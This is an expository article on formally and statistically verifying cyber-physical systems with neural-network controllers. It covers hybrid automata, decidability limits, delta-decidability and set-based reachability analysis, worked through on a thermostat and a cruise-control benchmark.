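# Statistical model checking and hybrid systems verification for cyber-physical systems with learned components

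## What has to be verified when a neural network controls a machine

A cyber-physical system, such as a car with cruise control or an insulin pump, combines software with a physical process that the software senses and acts on. Engineers call the physical process the plant and usually describe it with differential equations. The controller, the part of the software that decides what to do next, has traditionally consisted of handwritten formulas and rules that other people could read. Increasingly, it is a neural network, whose behaviour depends on thousands of numerical weights set by training. Verifying such a system means establishing, by proof or by statistics, that it meets a stated requirement, for instance that a car never comes too close to the one ahead.

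### Finite models and real-valued states

Many of the methods descend from model checking, which Clarke and Emerson, and independently Queille and Sifakis, proposed in the early 1980s for digital systems. The model is a finite graph. Each node is a state, one complete setting of the system's memory, and each arrow leads to a possible next state. The requirement is a formula of temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic.

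To check the requirement that a certain bad state never occurs, the algorithm starts with the initial states, adds every state that one arrow can lead to, and repeats until a round adds nothing new. It always stops, because the graph is finite. If the collected set contains no bad state, the requirement holds for every possible execution. If it contains one, the path leading there is a counterexample that an engineer can study. Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis (2009) write in their Turing Award lecture, *Model Checking*, that some people use model checkers just for these counterexamples.

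The difficulty is the number of states. A counter with n bits has 2ⁿ states, and n parallel processes with m states each can together have mⁿ. Plain enumeration can handle about a million states. Compact encodings of whole sets of states raised that limit to 10²⁰ and later beyond 10¹²⁰, at least for circuits and protocols with enough regularity.

A car's speed is a real number, so the car has infinitely many possible states. No list can hold them all, and the round-by-round collection may never finish. Dividing the state space into cells does not solve this by itself. The cruise-control example below has six real-valued variables, so a thousand cells along each makes 10¹⁸ cells, and a simulation from the middle of a cell proves nothing about the other points in it. The model is also inexact. Engineers can generate an exact finite model of a circuit from its design description, as Clarke and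 colleagues point out. Nobody can do that for a car, so a proof about the equations applies on the road only as far as the equations describe the real car.

### Hybrid automata, nondeterminism and disturbance

The usual model for a system that mixes discrete and continuous change is the hybrid automaton, which has a finite set of modes, each with its own differential equations, and rules for jumping between them. *The Theory of Hybrid Automata* (Henzinger, 1996) uses a thermostat as its first example. Let x be the temperature and x′ its rate of change. In the mode Off, the temperature falls according to x′ = −0.1x, and in the mode On, it rises according to x′ = 5 − 0.1x. The system starts in Off at 20 degrees. A jump condition allows the heater to turn on once x is below 19. An invariant lets the automaton stay in Off only while x is at least 18, so the heater must turn on at 18 degrees.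 Similarly, the heater may turn off above 21 degrees and must turn off at 22.

Solving the first equation gives x = 20e^(−0.1t), which reaches 19 degrees after 0.51 time units and 18 degrees after 1.05. The heater comes on at some moment in between. The model does not specify which moment or assign probabilities to the possibilities, and this is called nondeterminism. One initial state can therefore produce infinitely many traces, where a trace is the record of one run over time.

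*Verification of Hybrid Systems* (Doyen, Frehse and colleagues, 2018) defines the general safety problem in terms of reachable states. A state is reachable if some finite sequence of continuous flows and jumps leads to it from an initial state, and the automaton is safe if no reachable state is unsafe. Safety is easy to check for the thermostat because the temperature only falls in Off and only rises in On, and so never leaves the range from 18 to 22.

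Open choices matter more when people are part of the system. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes VerticalCAS, an aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark used in ARCH-COMP, a yearly friendly competition between verification tools. Every second, a neural network issues an advisory and the pilot responds with one of at most three accelerations. Ten steps allow up to 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences of responses, and the requirement has to hold for all of them. Some tools cannot handle the full set efficiently, so they fix a strategy for the pilot, which changes the result. From an initial climb rate of −22.5 feet per second, two of these tools prove the encounter safe when the pilot always picks the middle acceleration, but find a violation when the pilot always picks the one that brings the aircraft closer together.

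A disturbance is an influence on the plant that the controller does not command, such as a gust of wind. If the modeller states only its bounds, it is one more nondeterministic choice. For example, a unicycle benchmark in the same competition has an error term between −0.0001 and 0.0001, with no distribution. If the modeller also supplies a probability distribution, the disturbance is stochastic, and one can ask how probable a failure is.

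### Requirements on a trace

Many requirements involve timing as well as forbidden states, and signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for stating them. Its elementary statements compare a signal with a constant, and its temporal operators carry a time interval. For example, □[0,5] φ means that φ holds at every moment of the next five time units, and ◇[0,5] φ means that it holds at some moment within them. Maler and Ničković, in *Monitoring Properties of Analog and Mixed-Signal Circuits*, give an example from electronics that takes one line in STL: a signal must always stay below 6 in absolute value, and whenever a trigger rises, the signal must drop below 1 within 600 time units and stay there for at least 300.

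An STL formula is either true or false of a trace, but a function called robustness also measures by how much the trace satisfies or violates it (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026, *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*). A monitor, which is a program that checks single traces in this way, is useful for catching faults, but it does not show what happens on traces that nobody has simulated.

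### The closed loop and the cruise controller

A plant and its controller form a closed loop when each one's output feeds the other. A digital controller closes the loop at intervals. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) describes the usual arrangement, called sample-and-hold, in which the controller reads the plant's state once every period T and the command then stays constant until the next update. This makes the system hybrid even if the plant has only one mode, because the command jumps while the physical state changes continuously. A verifier that leaves out sample-and-hold can reach a different result. In the 2026 competition, the tool immrax treated the networks as acting continuously. Under that assumption, the controller of a single pendulum fails its requirement, whereas the three other tools proved the same controller correct with sample-and-hold.

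One benchmark from Sasaki and colleagues will serve as the running example. A car with a neural cruise controller, the "ego" car, follows a lead car that suddenly brakes. Each car has a position x, a speed v, an acceleration a and a commanded acceleration c, and both obey the same equations:

x′ = v, v′ = a, a′ = −2a + 2c − 0.0001v²

The actual acceleration thus follows the command with a lag of about half a second, and the last term is air drag. The lead car's command is −2 throughout. The ego car's command comes from a network of five layers with 20 neurons each, which acts every 0.1 seconds. Its inputs are the set speed of 30, the desired time gap of 1.4 seconds, the ego speed, the distance between the cars and their relative speed. Over the following 5 seconds the gap must never fall below 10 + 1.4 times the ego speed. In STL:

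□[0,5] (x_lead − x_ego − 1.4 v_ego ≥ 10)

| Quantity at the start | Range (metres, seconds) |
|---|---|
| Lead position | 90 to 110 |
| Lead speed | 32 to 32.2 |
| Ego position | 10 to 11 |
| Ego speed | 30 to 30.2 |
| Both accelerations | 0 |
| Gap (from 90 − 11 to 110 − 10) | 79 to 100 |
| Required gap (from 10 + 1.4 × 30 to 10 + 1.4 × 30.2) | 52 to 52.28 |

The requirement is stricter than avoiding a collision, since a car that follows at 45 metres violates it. The cars start with at least 26 metres more than the required gap. By a rough calculation, if the ego car held its speed, the gap after 5 seconds would be about 67 metres even from the least favourable starting point, some 15 more than required. To violate the requirement, the network would have to keep commanding an acceleration of nearly 1 metre per second squared behind a braking car. The physics makes this an easy case, and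 all four tools in the competition proved the requirement. For all of the infinitely many starting points, they had to rule out such sustained acceleration.

### Why checking the network alone is not enough

Much of the research on verifying neural networks leaves out the plant. Open-loop verification aims to show that the network's output has a given property for every input in a given set. *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes* (2022) mentions, as an example, the robustness of an image classifier against a certain amount of noise. For the cruise controller, the property might be that the network commands braking whenever the gap is too short.

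A network that passes that check could still break the requirement by braking too gently or by letting the gap close too fast beforehand. A failed check could also be harmless, because the inputs that come up while the car is driving depend on the plant and may never include the ones on which the network fails.

The outcome also depends on what the network did earlier. Five seconds at 0.1 seconds per step is 50 control steps. If the first command is slightly too high, then at the second reading the ego car is a little faster and the gap a little shorter than they should be, so the network responds to a different situation, and its response alters the third reading. The loop can damp or amplify such deviations, depending on its design, and nobody can tell which from the network's weights alone.

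The verifier's own errors feed back through the loop in the same way. A tool typically encloses the network's possible outputs in a set that is somewhat too large, propagates that set through the plant's equations, and starts the next step from the result. If each step stretched the set by 5 percent, 50 steps would stretch it about elevenfold. The set might then overlap the unsafe region even though no real trace enters it.

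Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, write the closed-loop problem down in discrete time. From a state x, with plant dynamics F, controller u, a matrix B that feeds the command into the plant, time step δ and a perturbation ε from a bounded set, the next state is

x + (F(x) + B u(x) + ε) δ

Applying this to the whole set of initial states gives a sequence of sets X₀, X₁, …, X_T. The system stays safe if no X_t contains a state that is unsafe at step t. A continuous-time version must also cover the times between steps.

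ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, shows why the distinction matters in practice. Researchers had compressed its large table of turn advisories a thousandfold into 45 neural networks, which became a popular test case for open-loop verifiers. A typical property was that the network must command a turn when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) analysed the networks in closed loop under favourable assumptions: perfect sensors, instant obedience to advisories and an intruder that only flies straight. They worked backwards, second by second, from states in which the aircraft are at the same altitude and within 500 feet of each other horizontally, using a version of the system that rounds the state before passing it to the networks. Where that version failed, they refined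 the rounding until they found cases where the original networks also let the aircraft collide. The networks came from an early prototype, so the result does not establish whether the finished system is safe, but it does show that years of open-loop analysis had not settled whether these networks prevented collisions.

Closed-loop verification is harder than open-loop verification, so its tools handle smaller networks. The best open-loop verifiers handle large networks on graphics processors, whereas the controllers in the 2026 competition have at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. Akinwande and colleagues still regard scalability as the central obstacle.

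### Three forms of answer

A method that says a closed loop is "safe" may mean one of three things:

1. **Every run is safe.**
2. **A run is safe with probability at least p.**
3. **With stated confidence, a run is safe with probability at least p.**

"Every run" covers all initial states in the given ranges, all nondeterministic choices and all disturbances within their bounds. A claim about every run needs no probabilities, and one bad trace refutes it. Tools that try to prove such a claim return one of three verdicts: verified, falsified by a counterexample, or unknown. An unknown verdict depends on the tool as much as on the system. In 2026, JuliaReach returned "unknown" for a quadrotor controller that two competing tools proved correct.

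A probability bound requires a distribution over whatever varies from run to run. The cruise benchmark gives only ranges, so the probability of a violation is undefined until a distribution is chosen. A hypothetical worse controller that fails exactly when the initial gap is below 79.5 metres is not safe on every run. But if both starting positions are uniformly distributed over their ranges, such gaps occur in only 0.6 percent of runs, and the controller is safe with probability 0.994. A distribution with more traffic at short distances would give a different probability for the same car. If every run is safe, the probability of safety is 1 under any distribution over the same ranges.

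The statistical answer comes from simulating a sample of runs, which may be misleading. Confidence is one minus the probability that the procedure gives a wrong answer. In the statement "with 99 percent confidence, a run is safe with probability at least 0.999", the 0.999 is a lower bound on the car's probability of a safe run, and the 99 percent measures how reliable the sampling procedure is. Further simulation can raise the confidence or tighten the bound, but it doesn't change the car's actual probability of a safe run.

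Getting this answer takes only a simulator, with no need to look inside the network or the plant. This makes the approach attractive for systems so complex that formal verification may be impossible. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) starts from such systems. Alongside estimating the probability of failure, it lists the related tasks of falsification, which is the search for a disturbance that makes the system fail, and finding the most likely failure. Either task can produce a counterexample that refutes the claim that every run is safe. A search that finds no failure does not by itself establish any of the three answers.

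## Which hybrid systems can be verified automatically

A problem is decidable if some algorithm always stops and answers every instance correctly. The problem here is reachability, which means determining whether any run can enter a given set of states, such as the unsafe ones. The round-by-round search decides reachability for finite models. No algorithm can decide it for hybrid automata in general, so theorists have looked for restricted classes in which it is decidable.

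### Clocks and regions

*A theory of timed automata* (Alur and Dill, 1994) extended finite automata with clocks, real-valued variables that all increase at rate 1. A jump can reset clocks to zero, and its condition can compare a clock with a constant. These automata can express, for example, that a channel delivers every message between 3 and 5 time units after receiving it.

Two clocks x and y have infinitely many pairs of values, but few of the differences affect which jumps are possible. Suppose that the automaton never compares x with a constant above 2, or y with one above 1. Then the exact value of x no longer matters once it is above 2. At x = 0.3 and y = 0.7, neither clock has reached 1, and y will reach it first. The same is true at x = 0.1 and y = 0.2, so the same sequences of jumps are possible from both points, with slightly different timing. At x = 0.7 and y = 0.3, x will reach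 1 first. A jump that requires x = 1 and y < 1 can then happen just by waiting, which is impossible from the other two points.

Alur and Dill therefore put two points in the same region if they agree on the whole-number part of each clock, on which clocks stand exactly at a whole number, and on the order of the fractional parts. Clocks beyond their largest constant count only as "beyond". The example has 28 regions:

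- 6 corner points, such as x = 0, y = 1
- 14 line segments, such as 0 < x = y < 1
- 8 open areas, such as 0 < x < y < 1

Both clocks run at the same rate, so a point moves diagonally upwards as time passes. From the region 0 < x < y < 1, it must enter the segment where y = 1 and x < 1. An algorithm can thus build a finite graph, in which each node combines a mode with a region, and search it like any other finite model. In one of Alur and Dill's examples, the automaton can enter a certain mode only with y = 1 and x > 1. The diagram has an arrow leading out of that mode, but the search shows that no run takes it.

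Alur and Dill's upper bound on the number of regions for n clocks is n! · 2ⁿ times the product of (2c + 2) over all clocks, where c is a clock's largest constant. For ten clocks with constants up to 10, the bound is about 10²³. The problem is PSPACE-complete, so an algorithm can solve it with memory polynomial in the input size, but every known algorithm needs exponential time in the worst case.

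### Where decidability ends

Few physical quantities rise at a constant rate of 1. *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?* (Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues, 1998) studies rectangular automata, in which each variable's rate can vary freely within an interval that depends on the mode. In the paper's example, the water level in a tank falls at 2 to 4 centimetres per second or rises at 1 to 3, depending on a valve.

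Reachability is decidable for initialized rectangular automata, which must reset a variable to a value from a fixed interval whenever the variable's rate interval changes. The proof replaces each variable with two that track its lowest and highest possible values. If the level starts at 10 centimetres and falls at 2 to 4 centimetres per second, then after 2 seconds the lower variable is 2 and the upper one is 6. Each new variable has a single fixed rate in each mode, so rescaling turns it into a clock. An automaton with n variables becomes a timed automaton with 2n + 1 clocks, and the problem remains PSPACE-complete.

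This class suits clocks that drift. HyTech, a model checker for hybrid automata, verified a protocol with such clocks that is used in Philips audio components. But the water tank is not initialized if the water level carries over when the valve switches, as most physical quantities do when the mode changes. The cruise controller's equations violate the other condition as well, because a car's position changes at a rate equal to its speed, which is another variable. Henzinger and Majumdar, in *Symbolic Model Checking for Rectangular Hybrid Systems*, point out that rectangular dynamics can approximate nonlinear ones as closely as desired, but that the original decidability proofs did not suggest practical algorithms.

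Henzinger and colleagues show that even small extensions of this class can make reachability undecidable. Reachability becomes undecidable if a timed automaton gets a single stopwatch, a variable that either runs at rate 1 or stops and keeps its value. The same happens if one variable runs at a fixed rate other than 1 and the automaton can compare variables with each other or copy one into another.

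### Counting with a stopwatch

The proof that reachability is undecidable for automata with a stopwatch uses two-counter machines. A two-counter machine is a program with two whole-number counters, which it can increase by 1, decrease by 1 or test for zero. No algorithm can decide for every such machine whether it halts. For any given machine, Henzinger and colleagues construct a stopwatch automaton that reaches a certain mode if and only if the machine halts. An algorithm that decides reachability for these automata would therefore also decide whether any two-counter machine halts, which is impossible.

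The automaton stores the counter value u as the clock value 2^(1−u), so the counts 0, 1, 2 and 3 become 2, 1, ½ and ¼. Because the clocks keep running, the automaton resets each one when it reaches 4. Each clock therefore returns to its old value after 4 time units, which make up one round. The stored value is the clock's value at the start of a round.

To decrease the counter, the automaton has to double the clock value. Suppose that a clock c and a stopwatch z both have the value 1 at the start of a round:

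1. The stopwatch stands still for 3 time units while c rises from 1 to 4.
2. The automaton resets c to 0 and starts the stopwatch.
3. The round ends 1 time unit later, when z has reached 2.

The stopwatch runs for exactly as long as the initial value of c, so it ends at twice that value. Another round copies the doubled value back into c. To increase the counter, the automaton picks a value nondeterministically, doubles it in the same way and continues only if the result equals c, so the chosen value must be half of c.

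All clock values lie between 0 and 4, so the construction relies on unlimited precision rather than unlimited values. A counter value of 100 is represented by a clock value of 2^(−99), which no physical device could maintain.

### Time bounds and over-approximation

One response to undecidability is to check only runs with a limited duration and a limited number of jumps. This is enough for the cruise controller, because its requirement covers only 5 seconds, or 50 control steps. A thermostat should work for years, however, and most of that time would go unchecked. The bounded problem is decidable if all conditions and rates are linear, because a tool can then compute exactly which states each further jump makes reachable, but it is undecidable for general nonlinear functions.

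A second response is to compute an over-approximation, a set that contains every reachable state and possibly others. If this set contains no unsafe state, the system is safe. If it does contain one, that state may be unreachable, so the tool has to return "unknown". Algorithms that compute reachable sets work this way. A barrier certificate is a single function that separates safe behaviour from unsafe states, and failing to find one is similarly inconclusive.

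### Delta-decidability

*δ-Decidability over the Reals* (Gao, Avigad and Clarke, 2012) changes the question slightly so that an algorithm can always answer it. Let m be the smallest value that the actual gap minus the required gap reaches in any run of the cruise controller. The car is safe if m is at least 0. A computer can approximate m as closely as desired, but if m is exactly 0, no approximation can rule out that m is slightly negative, so the computation never ends.

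The algorithm takes a tolerance δ, say 0.01 metres, and computes m with an error below δ/2. If the result is at least δ/2, then m is positive and the car is safe. Otherwise m is below δ, so a change of δ in the requirement would make the car unsafe. The algorithm always returns one of these two answers. If m is between 0 and δ, both are correct and it may return either.

The general theorem covers logical formulas over the real numbers in which every variable has a bounded range. The formulas may use any function that a computer can approximate to arbitrary precision, including sines, exponentials and the solutions of well-behaved differential equations. Gao and colleagues show that the general problem becomes undecidable if either the bounds or the tolerance is removed.

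Gao, Kong and colleagues (2014), in *δ-Complete Analysis for Bounded Reachability of Hybrid Systems*, apply the theorem to hybrid automata. They write the statement "some run with at most k jumps reaches an unsafe state" as a formula and loosen every inequality in it by δ. This loosens the model as well as the requirement. In their example of a bouncing ball, the ball may then bounce anywhere within δ of the ground, and its position after each stretch of flight may be off by δ. The analysis returns one of two answers:

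- **Safe:** the original model reaches no unsafe state within the bounds. The tolerance plays no part in this answer.
- **δ-unsafe:** the loosened model reaches an unsafe state. The original may or may not do so.

Gao and colleagues argue that a δ-unsafe system should count as unsafe, since real systems are always subject to small perturbations. That is reasonable if δ is smaller than the errors already in the model. Still, a "δ-unsafe" answer is weaker than a counterexample, because the unsafe run may not exist in the original model. A "safe" answer does not guarantee a margin of δ, because the algorithm may also return it for a system that is only barely safe.

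The tool dReach implements this analysis (Kong, Gao and colleagues, 2015). It translates the automaton, a maximum number of jumps and δ into a formula. A logic solver then chooses a sequence of modes, while numerical routines enclose the solutions of the differential equations and discard ranges of values that cannot satisfy the formula.

The theorem guarantees that the procedure stops, but not that it stops soon. The bounded problem is PSPACE-complete for systems with differential equations, and the worst-case running time grows exponentially with the precision and with the size of the variables' ranges. Gao and colleagues reported these times in 2014, on a desktop computer:

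| Model | Jumps | Differential equations in the formula | δ | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball with drag | 10 | 22 | 0.01 | 8 |
| Bouncing ball with drag | 20 | 42 | 0.01 | 39 |
| Quadcopter | 3 | 68 | 0.01 | 14 |
| Prostate cancer treatment | 2 | 10 | 0.005 | 346 |
| Prostate cancer treatment | 2 | 10 | 0.002 | 363 |

The number of equations is a poor predictor of running time. The cancer model has far fewer equations than the quadcopter model but took 25 times as long, and tightening δ hardly increased its running time. dReach did not finish in reasonable time on another system with just three equations and a few quadratic terms, because its routine for enclosing solutions produced ever larger sets. Flow*, a tool that computes reachable sets, handled the same system efficiently.

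### What a neural controller adds

Many controllers use the ReLU function, which returns its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Each ReLU neuron has two linear pieces, so the whole network is a piecewise-linear function. A network with 100 such neurons, like the cruise controller's, has up to 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, combinations of pieces. Many of these combinations cannot occur for any input, but a verifier has to determine which.

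Even without a plant, it is NP-complete to decide whether a neural network maps some input in a given set to an output in another given set. A proposed solution can be checked quickly, but every known algorithm needs exponential time to find one in the worst case. Katz and colleagues first stated this result, and Sälzer and Lange repaired gaps in the proof in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022). In their version, a proposed solution specifies which linear piece of its activation function each neuron uses. Fixing the pieces makes the network linear, so linear programming can either find a suitable input or show that none exists for that choice of pieces.

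The hardness proof encodes logical formulas as networks of neurons. For example, 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃) is 1 if at least one of three 0-or-1 inputs is 1, and 0 if none is. A method that always analysed networks quickly could therefore also solve hard logic puzzles quickly. The problem remains NP-complete for networks with a single hidden layer and one output. It becomes tractable if the number of ReLU neurons has a fixed limit, but this helps little with large networks.

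Reachability becomes undecidable when a neural network controls a plant in a closed loop with no limit on the number of steps. Schilling and Zimmermann (2024) prove this in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* for a plant that only returns the network's output as the next state. The network takes a line number and two counters as inputs, and each pass through its six hidden layers executes one instruction of a two-counter machine. The counters are whole numbers that can grow without limit, unlike any quantity in a car. But the paper also cites an older undecidability result for networks whose neurons cannot exceed 1, so limiting the values would not make the problem decidable.

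When a ReLU network is combined with a plant that is linear in each of its modes, such as a simple model of adaptive cruise control, an algorithm can compute exactly which states the system can reach after one step, two steps and so on. This is possible because the network and the plant each map a set with flat faces to a finite collection of such sets. The algorithm will find an unsafe state if one is reachable, and it always stops if the search is limited to 50 steps. However, 100 neurons over 50 steps amount to 5,000 two-way choices, or up to 2^5000 combinations to check.

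The benchmark car falls outside this class because of its air drag, and so does any network with smooth neurons, such as those based on exponentials. Delta-decidability covers both, but a single formula for the full 5 seconds would have to contain 50 copies of the network. Tools for closed loops with neural networks usually use over-approximation instead.

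## Computing the states a hybrid system can reach

Simulation follows one run at a time and can easily miss rare behaviour. In *Reachability Analysis for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Chen and Sankaranarayanan simulated 5,000 runs of a small hybrid automaton with three variables and four modes, starting from random points, and one mode was reached in only six runs. Reachability analysis works with sets of states instead. It encloses all the states the system can be in during a short time interval, then does the same for each following interval. The resulting chain of sets, called a flowpipe, contains every run. If no set in the chain contains an unsafe state, the system is safe for the time the chain covers.

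### The algorithm on a thermostat

The thermostat from the first section, whose heater turns on somewhere between 18 and 19 degrees, is simple enough to work through by hand. In this example, it starts in the mode Off at a temperature between 20 and 21 degrees, and the time step is 0.5.

1. Enclose the first step. Since x′ = −0.1x in Off, every temperature shrinks by a factor of e^(−0.05), or about 0.951, so 20 degrees becomes 19.02. During the first step, the temperature is therefore between 19.02 and 21.
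2. Repeat. Multiplying both ends by 0.951 gives the range for the second step, 18.10 to 19.98. The next two ranges are 17.21 to 19.00 and 16.37 to 18.07.
3. Apply the invariant, which removes everything below 18. The fifth range lies entirely below 18, so the flow in this mode ends after four steps.
4. Intersect with the guard, the condition that allows a jump. The second, third and fourth ranges contain temperatures below 19.
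5. Apply the jump. Turning on the heater does not change the temperature, so these three pieces become initial sets in the mode On. Merging them gives the single range from 18 to 19.

In On, the same procedure gives the ranges 18 to 20.51, 19.56 to 21.95 and 21.05 to 23.32. The invariant cuts the last range off at 22. Without that cut, the computed ranges would wrongly include 23 degrees. The heater may turn off between 21 and 22 degrees, and the temperature then falls until the heater turns on again between 18 and 19. The algorithm has already explored On from that range, so nothing new is left to explore, and these few steps cover all future time.

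For most systems, the search keeps finding new states, so tools stop at a fixed time horizon, such as 5 seconds in the cruise benchmark.

With several variables, a linear system has the form x′ = Ax + Bw, where A and B are matrices and w is a bounded disturbance. A time step of length τ multiplies the state by the matrix e^(Aτ), and the disturbance adds some vector from a set V. The sets of the flowpipe then follow the rule

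S_k = e^(Aτ) S_(k−1) ⊕ V

The symbol ⊕ stands for the Minkowski sum, which adds every point of one set to every point of the other. To build the first set, the algorithm takes the convex hull of the initial set and its image after one step, which is the smallest convex set that contains both. It then enlarges the hull by a computed margin, because a curved trajectory can bulge out between its start and its end. Althoff, Frehse and Girard (2021) explain in *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis* that the total error shrinks in proportion to τ, as long as the algorithm carries out every later set operation exactly.

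### Shapes for the sets

Whether exact operations are practical depends on how the computer stores the sets. The simplest choice is a box, with one interval per variable. If the ego car in the cruise benchmark starts between 10 and 11 metres and holds a speed between 30 and 30.2 metres per second for 5 seconds, it ends between 160 and 162 metres. The box for these final positions and speeds includes a car at 160 metres with a speed of 30.2 metres per second, but a car that fast would have reached at least 161 metres. Such impossible combinations make up half of the box's area.

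A zonotope keeps track of the connection between position and speed. It consists of a centre c and vectors g₁ to g_p, its generators:

{ c + α₁g₁ + … + α_p g_p : every αᵢ is between −1 and 1 }

The car's initial set has the centre (10.5, 30.1) and the generators (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.1). After 5 seconds, the centre is (161, 30.1) and the generators are (0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0.1). This parallelogram is exactly the set of possible states. To apply a linear map, the algorithm multiplies the centre and each generator by a matrix. For a Minkowski sum, it adds the centres and joins the two lists of generators. A cube in 100 dimensions needs 100 generators, although it has 2¹⁰⁰ corners. *Reachability of Uncertain Linear Systems Using Zonotopes* (Girard, 2005) applied this representation to linear systems with disturbances.

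A support function describes a convex set by how far it extends in each direction ℓ, measured as the largest value of ℓ · x over all points x in the set. This suits requirements that involve few directions. The cruise requirement, for example, depends only on the smallest value of x_lead − x_ego − 1.4 v_ego, which a tool can compute for a linear system without working out the set's full shape. If the tool needs the shape, it evaluates the support function in many directions and gets a polytope, a set with flat faces, that encloses the original set.

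Linear dynamics keep convex sets convex, but nonlinear dynamics can bend them into nonconvex ones. A Taylor model can represent these curved sets because it expresses the state as a polynomial in time and the initial values, plus an interval that bounds the polynomial's error. A polynomial zonotope extends an ordinary zonotope by allowing powers and products of the factors αᵢ. For example, it can represent the points (α, α²), which form an arc of a parabola that no ordinary zonotope can represent exactly.

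Althoff, Frehse and Girard compare how the cost of each operation grows with the number of variables n, for sets with about n generators or directions:

| Representation | Linear map | Minkowski sum | Intersection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | not exact | n | n |
| Polytope, stored as inequalities | n³ | 2ⁿ | constant |
| Zonotope | n³ | n | not exact |
| Support function | n³ | n | no direct formula |
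| Polynomial zonotope | n³ | n | not exact |

"Not exact" means the result generally has a different shape, so the tool has to enclose it in a larger set of the original kind. Polytopes are easy to intersect, but the algorithm also needs their Minkowski sums at every step, and these take too much computation in high dimensions.

### The wrapping effect

Repeated enclosure can make an analysis useless even if each enclosure looks harmless. Suppose a system rotates a square with sides of length 1 about its centre by 45 degrees per step. After one step, the square stands on a corner, and the smallest upright box around it has sides of length √2. If the analysis continues from this box, the next step also rotates the four corners that the enclosure added, and the new box has sides of length 2. After eight steps, the true square has made a full turn and is back where it started, but the computed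 box has sides of length 16 and 256 times the square's area.

Shorter time steps can make the box grow more, because the larger number of steps can outweigh the smaller stretch in each. A rotation by an angle θ below 90 degrees stretches the sides of the box by a factor of cos θ + sin θ. A full turn therefore stretches them about 72-fold in 16 steps of 22.5 degrees, and about 480-fold in 360 steps of 1 degree.

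Zonotopes avoid the problem here because their generators rotate. Disturbances bring the problem back because each Minkowski sum adds generators. To limit their number, a tool encloses the zonotope in one with fewer generators, and the extra volume again carries over into all later steps.

Linear systems, unlike nonlinear ones, permit a better order of computation because the effects of the initial state and of the disturbances add up. The algorithm computes S_k as Z_k ⊕ Y_k, where Z_k is the first set of the flowpipe moved forward k steps without disturbance, and Y_k is the sum of all disturbance effects so far. At each step, the matrix acts only on Z and on the most recent disturbance set, neither of which gains generators. Y grows only by adding new disturbance sets, so the dynamics never act on the errors made in simplifying it.

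### Nonlinear equations and large sets

One way to handle a nonlinear equation is to replace it with a linear one and treat the difference as a disturbance. The cruise benchmark has an air-drag term of −0.0001v². Around a speed of 30,

v² = 900 + 60(v − 30) + (v − 30)²

The first two terms are linear in v. If all speeds in the current set are within 0.5 of 30, the last term contributes at most 0.000025 metres per second squared to the acceleration, and a tool can account for it by adding an interval of that size. If the set is ten times as wide, the interval must be a hundred times as wide. A wider interval also makes the next set larger, which increases the next error.

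Taylor-model tools approximate the solution directly with a polynomial and guess an interval for the error. They then substitute both into the integral form of the differential equation. If the resulting interval lies inside the guess, the guess is a valid bound. Otherwise, they widen the guess or shorten the time step.

A larger initial set can greatly increase computation time with some tools. In the ARCH-COMP report on nonlinear dynamics, Geretti, Alexandre dit Sandretto and colleagues (2026) describe a seven-variable model of enzyme activity with initial sets of three sizes. With each variable within 0.01 of its central value, the tool CORA took 9 seconds. Within 0.1, linearisation was no longer enough, so CORA used polynomials and took 248 seconds. DynIbex went from 12 seconds to 1,820 and had to split the larger set into 64 pieces. JuliaReach took about a second for every size.

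Most tools use Taylor polynomials, which are accurate near one point but may be inaccurate across a wide set, and raising their degree does not always help. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*, illustrate this with the function 1/(1 + 25x²) for x between −1 and 1. Its Taylor series around 0 converges only for x between −0.2 and 0.2. With degree 10, the Taylor enclosure is 30 million times as wide as the true range of values, and a higher degree makes it wider still. A Chebyshev polynomial of the same degree, which fits the whole interval, gives an enclosure only 1.3 times as wide as the true range. Vehicle and orbital models contain similar fractions. With Chebyshev polynomials, Xie and Alanwar proved some requirements that had been "unknown" with Taylor polynomials, although their proofs cover a discrete-time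 version of each system.

### Guards and false alarms

Jumps cause a different kind of loss. A flowpipe usually takes several time steps to cross a guard, and each step produces a separate initial set for the next mode. If every set led to three new ones at each jump, as in the thermostat's first jump, twelve jumps would produce more than half a million sets. The usual remedy, clustering, merges the pieces into one larger set. For the thermostat, merging added no states because the pieces were overlapping intervals. In higher dimensions, the merged set usually fills the gaps between the pieces with unreachable states, which then add to the wrapping effect.

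The intersection can also be inexact. A flat guard cuts a zonotope into a shape that is generally not a zonotope, so the tool has to enclose it again. Althoff, Frehse and Girard point out that smaller time steps cannot remove this error. Splitting the initial set can, but it multiplies the number of sets.

Researchers have therefore developed representations with exact intersections. Althoff and Krogh introduced zonotope bundles, which store a list of zonotopes without computing their intersection, but Minkowski sums are no longer exact. *Hybrid Polynomial Zonotopes* (2025) extends polynomial zonotopes with intersections and unions, for hybrid systems with nonlinear dynamics.

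All these errors enlarge the flowpipe, so they can cause false alarms but cannot make the analysis miss a reachable unsafe state. Suppose an unsafe region begins 3 units to the right of the rotating square's centre. The true square never extends more than 0.71 units from its centre, so the system is safe, but after six steps the computed box extends 4 units and overlaps the unsafe region. This overlap is not a counterexample, because the analysis does not record which starting point, if any, leads there.

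Chen and Sankaranarayanan, for example, used Flow* to compute bounds on a patient's blood glucose over 24 hours for two versions of an insulin pump's control algorithm. For one version, the flowpipe stayed below 260 milligrams per decilitre, which proves that the patient's glucose does too. For the other, the flowpipe crossed that limit, so the analysis leaves open whether the patient's glucose ever could.

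After such a result, an engineer can try again with shorter steps, more generators or a higher polynomial degree, or split the initial set. Splitting quickly increases the amount of computation. The cruise benchmark has four variables with a range of starting values, so halving each range gives 16 separate problems and quartering each gives 256.

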